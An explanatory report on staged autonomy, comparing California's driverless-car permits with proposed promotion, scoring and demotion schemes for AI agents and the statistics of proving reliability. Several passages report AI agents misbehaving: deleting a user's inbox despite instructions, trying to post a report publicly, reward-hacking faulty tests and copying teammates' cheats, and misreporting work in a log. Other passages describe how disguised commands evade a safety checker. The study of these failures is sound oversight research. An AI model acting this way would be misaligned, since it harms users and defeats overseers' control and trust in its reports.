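| Testing with a driver | Driving on public roads with a trained person ready to take over |
| Driverless testing | Driving with nobody at the wheel and a remote link to the company |
| Deployment | Use by the public outside a test |

A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which has its own steps. To advance, the company submits an application that describes where and in what conditions the car can drive, and certifies that it has tested the car and considers it safe. Regulators then decide whether to approve it. The 2018 rules did not require companies to meet a specific crash rate, and in April 2025 the DMV proposed adding minimum test mileages.

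Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, is an example of demotion. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Later that month, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet in the city.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It called the cars an unreasonable risk to the public and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the suspension returned it to the first stage. Cruise never rebuilt its driverless taxi business, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

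Once the DMV acted, it demoted Cruise quickly, but by then Cruise had passed every stage and someone had been seriously injured. Pedestrians get trapped under cars so rarely that a company could drive for years without it happening, and no one could tell from its clean record how its cars would respond.

The case also shows that regulators need honest reports from the company, just as supervisors need honest trainees. Since July 2026, a California law has given the state another source of information by letting police issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These notices could become something like a driver's demerit record.

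### Can staging take credit for Waymo's safety record?

Waymo has the strongest published results. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2025) covers driving in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

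The researchers worked for Waymo, although the study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention. Human drivers also report only some of their minor crashes, while Waymo must report nearly all of its crashes, so researchers have to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. The differences are too large for errors in that estimate to explain easily.

The study's results are still not evidence for staging. The study compares driverless cars with human drivers, and nobody has launched a similar car without stages for comparison. Two of the four cities are in Arizona and Texas, which did not have California's sequence of permits, so California's rules can't explain the whole result. But Waymo chose to expand gradually there too, moving from cars with safety drivers to cars without them and from small areas to larger ones.

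Cruise went through the same California permit stages as Waymo with a very different outcome, which suggests that the quality of the car and the company mattered more than the permits. The permits may still have limited the damage, because Cruise was operating in only a few cities when its car dragged a pedestrian, and the DMV could take away its permit.

### Designs for software agents

No regulator decides when an AI agent doing office work may be given more autonomy, so companies that use these agents need their own rules. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) offers one of the most detailed designs. It adds rules for moving between levels of autonomy, which Feng and colleagues' framework lacks.

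Each skill has its own level, so an agent could be free to schedule meetings while a person still reviews its contracts:

- **Observe only.** The agent watches people work and produces nothing.
- **Sandbox.** It writes drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews all of them.
- **Draft.** It produces work ready to use, and a person approves each piece before it has any effect.
- **Autonomous.** It acts alone under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

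An agent needs only a person's approval to leave the observation stage. After that, promotion depends on its correction rate, the share of its outputs that a person had to correct. The system groups outputs into windows of equal size. To advance, an agent must have a correction rate that is below a set limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the company has a reliable way of scoring quality, enough outputs must also pass that test. A person must then approve the promotion.

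Suppose the limit is 5% and the agent's correction rate over four windows is 20%, 12%, 8% and 4%. The agent qualifies because 4% is below both the limit and the earlier 20%. But under a literal reading of the rule, an agent that needed no corrections in any window would never qualify, because its rate could not fall below zero. A company could easily fix this by requiring that the rate not rise.

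The agent automatically loses a level on that skill as soon as its correction rate goes above a second limit or the requests look too unfamiliar. It then has to qualify again and get fresh approval. This makes a promotion easier to reverse than formal entrustment seemed to some Dutch supervisors.

The weak point is the correction rate, which falls when the agent improves but also when the reviewer stops reading carefully. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend planting occasional test cases to check that the reviewer is paying attention. The problem gets worse at the top level, where a person looks only at exceptions. Fewer checks mean fewer corrections, so the signal that should trigger a demotion weakens just as the agent gains the power to do harm. Monitoring for unfamiliar requests helps only if the mistakes come from those requests.

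Weber and Taneja's pilot measured the quality of answers but did not test any of this staging, since no agent earned or lost a level. It used 40 to 60 prompts per comparison and used another AI model to score the answers. Giving the agent material about an expert's methods raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. The score dropped to 0.930 when the topic changed, and switching technique restored it. Weber and Taneja say they meant the pilot only to illustrate the mechanisms.

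### Amazon's scoring system

In *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a design that companies can build with its products. The design scores each agent from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, efficiency for 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
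|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0 to 40 | Read and list information |
| Supervised | 41 to 70 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71 to 90 | Execute and modify, with unusual actions flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91 to 100 | Everything, with checks only afterwards |

Every new agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. To advance, it must score at least five points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole window. This margin keeps agents near a boundary from moving back and forth between tiers. An agent is demoted immediately if its safety score falls below a minimum or someone tries to hijack it with hidden instructions. Unlike the Digital Apprentice, the design describes no human sign-off for promotion.

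If operators reject 15% of an agent's proposed actions, its safety score can't exceed 85. With perfect marks on everything else, its total could still reach 97, enough for full access. Only the separate safety minimum could stop the promotion, and AWS leaves it to companies to set that minimum.

The design also assigns one tier to the whole agent, so an agent could earn its score by looking up thousands of orders correctly and then gain permission to delete accounts, a task it has never done. A clean year of restricted driving has the same limitation. The Digital Apprentice is better on this point because it sets a separate level for each skill.

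Some of AWS's other safeguards don't depend on the score. Software outside the agent blocks forbidden actions, so the agent can't override the limit. Any change to the agent's instructions or tools triggers new tests, and a single unauthorised action in a simulated attack stops the release. The system also mixes fake cases with known answers into real work, which is a more direct check than waiting for an operator to notice a mistake.

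AWS reports no results from companies using the design, so we don't know whether agents under it cause less harm than agents with fixed permissions.

Other proposals are less specific. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages, from agents that only advise to agents that act within set policies. Progress would depend on demonstrated reliability. The paper's example, an agent that answers customers' emails, is hypothetical.

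### How users widen permissions themselves

Many people already expand an agent's autonomy without any formal scheme. The AI company Anthropic studied this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), using data from its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks before it takes many actions, but users can let it act without asking.

New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

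The change resembles the way a supervisor informally comes to trust a resident. Users give the agent more permission when they feel comfortable, and they can withdraw it at any moment. Their growing trust may be well founded, since they learn which tasks the agent handles well, but it may also reflect boredom with approval requests. Selection could also explain part of the pattern, because people who had bad experiences probably stopped using the agent long before their 750th session.

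The study measured how much freedom people gave the agent, but not whether those who gave it more had more accidents. A company would need to know that before giving an agent the same freedom.

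## How long a record should an AI agent need before it gets more freedom?

To show with 95% confidence that an AI agent fails less than once in N tasks, a company needs about 3N tasks in a row without a failure. Companies can collect that much evidence for frequent, low-stakes work, but they often can't collect enough to show that disasters are sufficiently rare. The record also applies only to the same agent doing similar tasks in similar conditions, so a new model or a new permission can make much of it irrelevant.

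### The rule of three

Suppose every task has the same chance p of failure, independent of the others. The chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, so an agent with a higher failure rate would probably have failed at least once. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

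Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in series of more than 30 keyhole surgery patients. The table applies it to an agent that does 10,000 tasks a day.

| Clean tasks | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
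|---|---|---|
| 50 (the window in Amazon's design) | 6% | 600 |
| 250 (the first phase in Utah) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The limit is the highest plausible failure rate given the agent's record. After ten clean tasks, the exact limit is 25.9%, but *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) calculates that the chance of failure on the eleventh task is only about 8.3%, assuming every failure rate was equally likely at the start. The paper objects to promoting an agent after ten clean approvals because a flawless agent and one with a 25% failure rate could both produce that record.

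If an agent fails even once, the company needs a longer record. One failure in n tasks raises the 95% upper limit on the agent's failure rate to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n.

A low failure rate per task can still produce several failures over many tasks. At a rate of 0.5%, an agent working alone on 1,000 tasks would fail five times on average and have a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. Taneja and Weber therefore suggest that a company with a fixed limit on failures per quarter work backwards from that limit.

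Estimating the risk of rare disasters takes a far longer record. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. Showing that their death rate is 20% lower would take about 11 billion miles. Reported injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse than human drivers on that measure.

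By that measure, the 56.7 million miles in Waymo's study are plenty for judging injuries but only a fifth of the minimum for judging deaths. Kalra and Paddock conclude that nobody can prove self-driving cars safe by test driving before the public uses them. They recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in, which supports granting autonomy in stages.

Software agents can build a record faster than cars can. An agent doing 10,000 tasks a day finishes 30,000 in three days, but somebody still has to check them, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each.

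### Missed failures and similar tasks

The rule of three assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only 70%, 300 tasks with no noticed failures show only that the rate of noticeable failures is below 1%. The upper limit on the overall failure rate is 1% divided by 0.7, or about 1.4%.

The 70% is an estimate. A company can measure it by planting known errors, but if reviewers catch 14 of 20, their true catch rate could be as low as 49%, which would put the limit at about 2%. Reviewers may also miss subtle errors more often than the planted ones.

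An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent could be a poor check on it, because the two may fail at the same tasks. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave two copies of one small model 6,000 retail and financial tasks that software could score as right or wrong. The first copy failed 2,366 tasks, and the second failed 2,177 (92%) of those same tasks. When a different company's model replaced the second copy, the figure was still 87%.

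In that experiment the second copy received the first one's work, so it may have picked up some of the first one's errors. But the strong link also appeared when agents worked separately. The study doesn't measure review directly, and checking an answer may be easier than producing one. If a copy caught only the 8% of failures that it would not have made itself, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 apparently clean tasks would be about 12.5%.

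Similar tasks also weaken a record. If an agent's 300 tasks came in batches of ten near-identical requests that succeed or fail together, they would count as only 30 independent tests, and the limit would be 10%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that under some cautious starting beliefs, a longer run of successes eventually reduces confidence, because a very long run without failures can also be a sign that the tests were too alike to expose a fault.

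Human corrections can make the agent look better than it is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting which customer's data it covers. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would repeat the error on its own. A company should therefore count a corrected task as a failure if the correction mattered. It should also keep rejected and abandoned tasks in the record, and update the record when a failure is discovered later. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that their record measures how often the agent fails under review, while the company needs to know how often it will fail without review. They know of no way to determine the second rate from the record alone.

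### Average success hides severe failures

Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 refunds. The first makes 20 mistakes of $10 each, for a total of $200. The second makes a single mistake of $50,000. Their success rates are 98% and 99.9%, so a company that promotes agents based on success rate would choose the second, even though its mistake cost 250 times as much as all of the first agent's combined.

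Separate limits for minor and severe failures solve part of this problem. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, requires an error rate below a set level and no critical errors. An agent must spend at least three work cycles at the lowest level before its first promotion, then at least five before the second and eight before the third. A critical error leads to immediate demotion, which any team member can trigger without formal approval.

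Three cycles are still a short test for critical errors. If a team's cycle covered 20 tasks, the agent could be promoted after 60 tasks, when its true rate of critical errors could still be as high as 5%. Immediate demotion helps only after the first critical error.

For some actions, no realistic record would be enough. Jarmak argues that when a failure is rare and severe, a company may never collect enough cases to justify removing human approval, even if every case so far has gone well. Taneja and Weber's system always requires permission for 13 of its 33 kinds of action, including deleting a code repository and changing who has access to a system. They argue that an irreversible action stays irreversible however clean the agent's record is.

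### Fixed thresholds, Bayesian estimates and sequential tests

Many promotion rules use a fixed threshold, often with little evidence for it. Jarmak traces one proposed figure, 95% of actions approved without changes, to a single article that reports no measurements to support it. A percentage also doesn't show the sample size, since 9 out of 10 and 90 out of 100 are both 90%.

Taneja and Weber calculate the threshold from the failure rate a company will tolerate. For a 5% limit, an agent needs 59 clean approvals in a row, and for a 2% limit it needs 149. Each rejection resets the count to zero.

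The reset lets an agent try again indefinitely, so the rule delays bad agents without ever ruling them out. An agent that fails exactly 5% of the time will reach a run of 59 after 392 approvals on average, and one that fails 10% of the time will take about 5,000. Taneja and Weber present the 392 approvals as the burden of being cautious, but the same repeated attempts also let bad agents pass.

*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) proves that if a developer keeps checking the evidence for an AI system's answer and releases the answer as soon as the evidence passes a threshold meant for a single check, the promised error rate no longer holds. The paper compares this to "p-hacking", in which a researcher keeps analysing data until a result looks significant.

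A Bayesian estimate starts with a belief about the likely failure rate and updates it after each task. A failure lowers confidence without wiping out the earlier record. The starting belief is hard to choose, and it strongly affects the estimate when there have been no failures. After 300 clean tasks, two standard "neutral" starting beliefs give average failure rates of 0.33% and 0.17%, or 33 and 17 failures a day at 10,000 tasks a day. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends basing the starting belief on what is already known, such as how similar systems have performed, instead of using a "neutral" one.

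A sequential test lets a company check the record after every task without raising the risk of a wrong promotion. Suppose it wants to promote agents that fail 1% of the time and keep out those that fail 5% or more:

1. The agent's score starts at 1.
2. Each success multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.
3. The company promotes the agent if the score reaches 20.

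An agent that fails at least 5% of the time has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20, however long it runs. The table compares the three methods for the same 5% limit. The Bayesian method assumes at the start that all failure rates are equally likely, and it promotes an agent when there is a 95% chance that the agent's failure rate is below 5%.

| Method | Tasks needed with no failures | Tasks needed with one failure |
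|---|---|---|
| Fixed run with a reset | 59 | 59 more after the failure |
| Bayesian estimate | 58 | 92 |
| Sequential test | 73 | 113 |

The sequential test takes longer for good agents. One that fails 1% of the time would need about 120 tasks on average, compared with about 80 under the reset rule, but closing the loophole is worth the roughly 40 extra tasks.

Bhardwaj and colleagues use a test of this kind and point out that it doesn't require failures to be independent. In their trials it approved unreliable systems at most 4.7% of the time, within the 5% they allowed. But approval is permanent, even if the score later drops sharply, so a company needs a separate test to decide when to reduce an agent's freedom.

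A company could run the score in reverse to decide when to demote an agent. Each failure would multiply the score by 5 and each success by 0.96, the score would never fall below 1, and the company would demote the agent when it reached 20. Two failures with no more than five successes between them would trigger a demotion, as would three with no more than 44. Surgical educators follow trainees' progress with cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts, which are based on the same idea. At thousands of tasks a day, even a good agent would sometimes have such a bad run by chance, so a busy company would need a threshold higher than 20.

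Published designs have simpler rules for demotion. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that repair computer networks and lose a level of autonomy for one type of incident if their failure rate on it exceeds a limit within a set time. If failures rise across all types, the whole system can go back to only giving advice.

### Testing the Digital Apprentice's formula

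Under the formula in The Digital Apprentice, an agent can get more freedom only if the share of its outputs that people correct is below a limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. Weber and Taneja don't specify the limit or the number of outputs in a window, so the length of the required record could vary widely.

Suppose the limit is 5%, and people correct 1% of one agent's outputs and 10% of another's. Neither agent is improving. The table shows how often each would meet both conditions at any one check.

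| Outputs per window | Agent with 1% corrected | Agent with 10% corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 27% |
| 100 | 35% | 6% |

With windows of 20, the worse agent qualifies more often. The better agent usually has no corrections in either window, so its count can't fall, while the worse agent's count varies enough to make it look as if it is improving. With larger windows, the better agent qualifies more often, but it still fails most checks.

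The formula can't promote the worse agent without a person's approval, but it would still send that person the wrong agent. Dropping the requirement to improve and using larger windows would fix most of the problem.

### What a record does not cover

The arithmetic so far assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones. That assumption fails when an agent gets wider permissions. In Amazon's design, for example, an agent that earned the power to delete accounts through a record of looking up orders would face a task unlike those in its record. Jarmak notes that hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace the passwords and keys a system uses. Another restart usually fixes a failed one, but a mishandled key change can lock the operators out.

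An agent's record on simple tasks reveals little about how it will handle harder ones, even when its permissions stay the same, just as simple operations revealed little about how residents would manage complex ones alone. The agent may also behave differently when nobody checks its work.

Hostile inputs differ from ordinary ones because an attacker looks for the cases that fail. An agent that mishandles one type of message in 10,000 may have a nearly perfect record with ordinary customers but fail every time against someone who has found that type.

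Taneja and Weber's own safety software, which checks an agent's commands before they run, performed much better when the agent was following ordinary instructions than when commands were disguised. Under ordinary instructions, it stopped all 23 of the agent's attempts to do something that always needs permission. When the researchers disguised dangerous commands, it detected only 52% on average across eight techniques. It detected none of the three cases in which the agent would download a program with one command and run it with another.

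Conditions can also change while the agent stays the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose tests assumed a certain level of market volatility. If markets become much more volatile, the agent's record no longer supports the freedom it has, even if it hasn't made a mistake. The company could lower the agent's trading limits or require human approval until conditions return to normal.

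### Should an update reset the record?

Jarmak argues that changing the model, the instructions or the software around the model reopens the question of how much freedom the agent should have. Shajari writes that a company shouldn't assume an agent should keep its authority after a change just because its identity is the same. Returning the agent to its starting level of freedom after each change is the safest response, but it is expensive and could discourage a company from installing updates that fix faults.

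Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose giving a system partial credit for its old record when its operating context changes. In their example, a self-driving car with a clean record in winter will now drive in summer. The safety assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because 9% of summer driving situations are adverse, compared with 14% in winter. The aim is to show that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations.

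In this example, 1,000 clean winter situations can replace about 120 summer ones. After 200 clean summer situations, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the car meets the target. Adding 1,000 clean winter situations raises this to 89.9%, and more winter driving would add little. A long record in old conditions can therefore shorten testing in new ones but can't replace it.

The car's software doesn't change in the example, and the researchers leave updates to future work. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies similar reasoning to a new version of a car. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, all the old version's miles without a death count towards the new version. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, an old record of the right length can still be enough on its own.

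Such confidence is hard to justify for an AI agent, because a new model can be better on average but worse at a particular task. A company can get some evidence by rerunning old tasks on the new version. Under *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, an agent automatically loses a level if reruns show that a model upgrade has worsened an important measure. Reruns are cheap and quick, but they can only test situations the company has already seen.

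Regulators of medical devices face the same question when a product changes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list the US Food and Drug Administration's test of "substantial equivalence" among several rules based on the idea that a new or modified system should be no worse than the existing one. They object that such rules don't specify how much weight to give the earlier judgement once new evidence arrives. In practice, assessors often either accept the old record in full or discard it. Utah's agreement with Doctronic in effect keeps the full record after an update.

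How much of the agent's record resets should depend on what changed. A new tool needs its own record from zero, since the agent has never used it. A new model calls for closer review of everything the agent does, but good results on old tasks could shorten that period. In either case, the company must also deal with actions it approved before the change that are still pending. In Shajari's design, each trade waiting in a queue includes the version number of the permission that allowed it. If the agent's permissions have changed by the time the trade reaches the front, the system rejects the trade, and the agent has to ask again.

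## Which safeguards carry over to AI agents?

Limits on what an agent can do carry over best, because software can enforce them whether or not the agent learns. Task-by-task permission, demotion and local testing also carry over, but agents need more testing than hospitals require of trainees. Human review works badly when people approve many routine actions, and better when a skilled person examines a few important ones. These safeguards don't protect people whose agents stay outside the scheme.

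| Safeguard | What it requires | Do AI agents meet the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on conditions | Danger that clusters in conditions a rule can name | Mostly, but harm can also come from permitted actions |
| Permission by task | Success on some cases that predicts success on similar ones | Partly, after repeated tests |
| Human review | A reviewer who notices errors in time | Often not |
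| Demotion | Someone who spots the failure and can withdraw permission | Withdrawal is easy, spotting the failure is not |
| Expiry and local checks | A new test when time or place changes the conditions | Yes, if somebody runs the test |
| Coverage | Few ways around the scheme | No |

### Limits on tools, data and spending

A limit on night driving protects teenagers without making them better drivers. The equivalent for an AI agent is a limit on which tools it can use, what data it can read, how much it can spend, or whether it can take irreversible actions. These limits are easier to enforce than a night driving limit because software can check every action before it takes effect, while police can't watch every car.

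The check has to be enforced outside the agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and didn't stop when told to. If the email account had blocked all deletions, the messages would have been safe even if the agent ignored the instruction.

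One common limit is a sandbox, a closed-off environment where an agent can act freely without affecting anything outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The protection depends on someone setting the boundary correctly. Strict enforcement is possible but not yet normal. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the commercial agents it reviewed relied mostly on approval from users or an AI reviewer.

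A rule written in plain language is also harder to enforce than a curfew, because software must work out which actions the rule covers. Yan had an AI model sort tools into categories such as spending and deleting, using only their names and descriptions. If a user had banned one category, the system would have missed 14% of the tools in it. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced that to 11%.

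Users may not set firm limits even when they can. Yan asked 35 people without a software background to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so most of the limits still depended on human review.

An agent can also cause harm while staying within its limits. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it, but a rule that allowed uploads would not have. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

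A night limit on driving has the same gap, because most teenage driving deaths happen at other times of day.

### Do agents need a passenger rule?

Passengers raise teenagers' crash risk, and other agents can have a similar effect on an AI agent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one wrong test that no correct program could pass. Vaid told agents to report impossible tasks and not to write code just to satisfy the test, and counted such code as cheating.

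Some agents worked alone, while others could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted the code. The table gives results for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Its rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
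| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

An agent can therefore earn a clean record while working alone and start misbehaving as soon as it joins a team. In another model, gpt-4.1, a single example of an accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%, so a limit of one bad influence, like the one-passenger limits for new drivers in some states, would do little here.

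Vaid offers two explanations, and both are probably right. The "accepted" label seems to act as permission, since agents copied the same cheat less often without it. Agents can also learn a working method from the record, which would explain why many copied a cheat even when it had been rejected.

A passenger rule for agents would limit what they see of each other's work. Vaid suggests marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would keep most cheats from being marked that way. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody has tested this. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system accepted a cheat than afterwards. With a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% who copied an accepted one.

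Starting a new agent for each task may also help. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a company can't assume that one brand is safe.

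Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so we can't infer from the results how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary office work. The results are still a good reason for a company to test an agent in a team before relying on its record from working alone.

### Permission for one task at a time

A hospital that lets a student do routine check-ups assumes that someone who has measured several patients' blood pressure correctly will do the same for the next patient. AI systems, however, can fail on a task that looks almost identical to one they have just done well.

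*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of answering all four versions correctly four times each averaged 85.8%.

That is still better than we would expect if errors were random. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors spread evenly, would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The errors must therefore cluster in certain groups of questions. This supports granting permission by task, because a model tends to be reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, and repeated testing can show which.

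The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so these failure rates are higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions. People were 91% accurate on the original versions of the questions. The models answered without tools, so the study is only indirect evidence about agents.

Agents are inconsistent too. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran identical tasks and found that the share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18% to 46%, depending on the agent. Again, a few tasks accounted for most of the variation, and results on the typical task hardly changed. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), 22.5% of model-task pairs on one benchmark had both successes and failures.

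*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) concludes that making a system more capable does not automatically make it more reliable, so developers need to measure capability and reliability separately.

Permission by task therefore carries over if the company defines each task narrowly and tests many variations of it, several times each. Utah's separate count for each group of medicines follows the same principle. Five good attempts, the minimum for each measurement in the Utrecht check-up, would be far too few for an agent, but an agent can repeat a test hundreds of times in an afternoon.

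### When does human review catch errors?

An attending physician can protect a patient from a resident's mistake even if the resident learns nothing from it. But the attending has to pay attention, know enough to recognise the mistake, and see more than the resident's account. People who review AI agents often fall short on all three.

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. That could be reasonable, since most commands are safe. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that people may also approve prompts out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with their work.

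Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that uses an AI model to judge each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was using this result to promote its automated check, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. Developers working on their own projects might be more careful. But the stakes were equally low throughout each session, so low stakes can't easily explain why the testers got worse as the session went on.

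An agent's record would be much less useful if reviewers caught only 13.6% of its failures. After 300 tasks in which they found none, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 7%, instead of the 1% it would be if they caught every failure.

People review an agent's actions better when prompts are few and clear. In Yan's study, people who were asked to approve each action in a simulated day blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the user's request. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and seven of them concerned such actions, so participants had frequent reminders to stay alert.

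Showing people only the doubtful actions did not improve on that. An AI reviewer handled eight harmless actions itself and passed the other ten to people, including all seven that overreached. People blocked those seven 54% of the time. They may have approved some of them deliberately, because an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight can be welcome.

### Errors that look like good work

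Reviewers have more trouble catching an error when the result looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made errors the standard checks couldn't detect. Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 tasks. When they missed it, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

People who caught an error spent almost twice as long on the task as those who didn't, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Advanced programmers also did better than beginners, fixing 57% of the errors compared with 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

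A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors in tasks that came right after one, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a run of good work can lead people to check the agent less carefully.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment that suggests the same thing. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were all correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The study had no group without the ten correct suggestions, so it can't show how much they contributed to the drop.

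Training people to use AI doesn't stop its errors from misleading them. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases. Those whose AI advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those who got error-free advice. The doctors were free to ignore the AI, and about 70% of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

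Better displays have so far improved overseers' speed more than their accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a screen that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't clearly improve, and they were more confident when they were wrong. In an earlier part of the study, one participant believed an agent's claim in its log that it had added three items to an order, although the browser showed only two.

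Expert review can work well when the expert has time and can see the original evidence. In O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, nine general cardiologists used records, raw heart scans and test results to assess 107 patients, with or without an AI system. They reported that the AI had invented something clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. In one case, the AI described a heart muscle abnormality that wasn't in the imaging report, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it.

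Specialists who didn't know which assessments had used AI found significant errors in 13.1% of those that had and 24.3% of those that hadn't. Doctors therefore did better with AI than alone, though some errors still got through.

For an AI agent, these results support automated checks on routine actions and human review of a few consequential ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That review is more likely to work if the reviewer hasn't already had to approve dozens of harmless commands.

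### Demotion, expiry and local checks

Demoting a resident protects patients immediately by putting a supervisor back in the room. Software can demote an agent even faster. If Claude Code's automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the system goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

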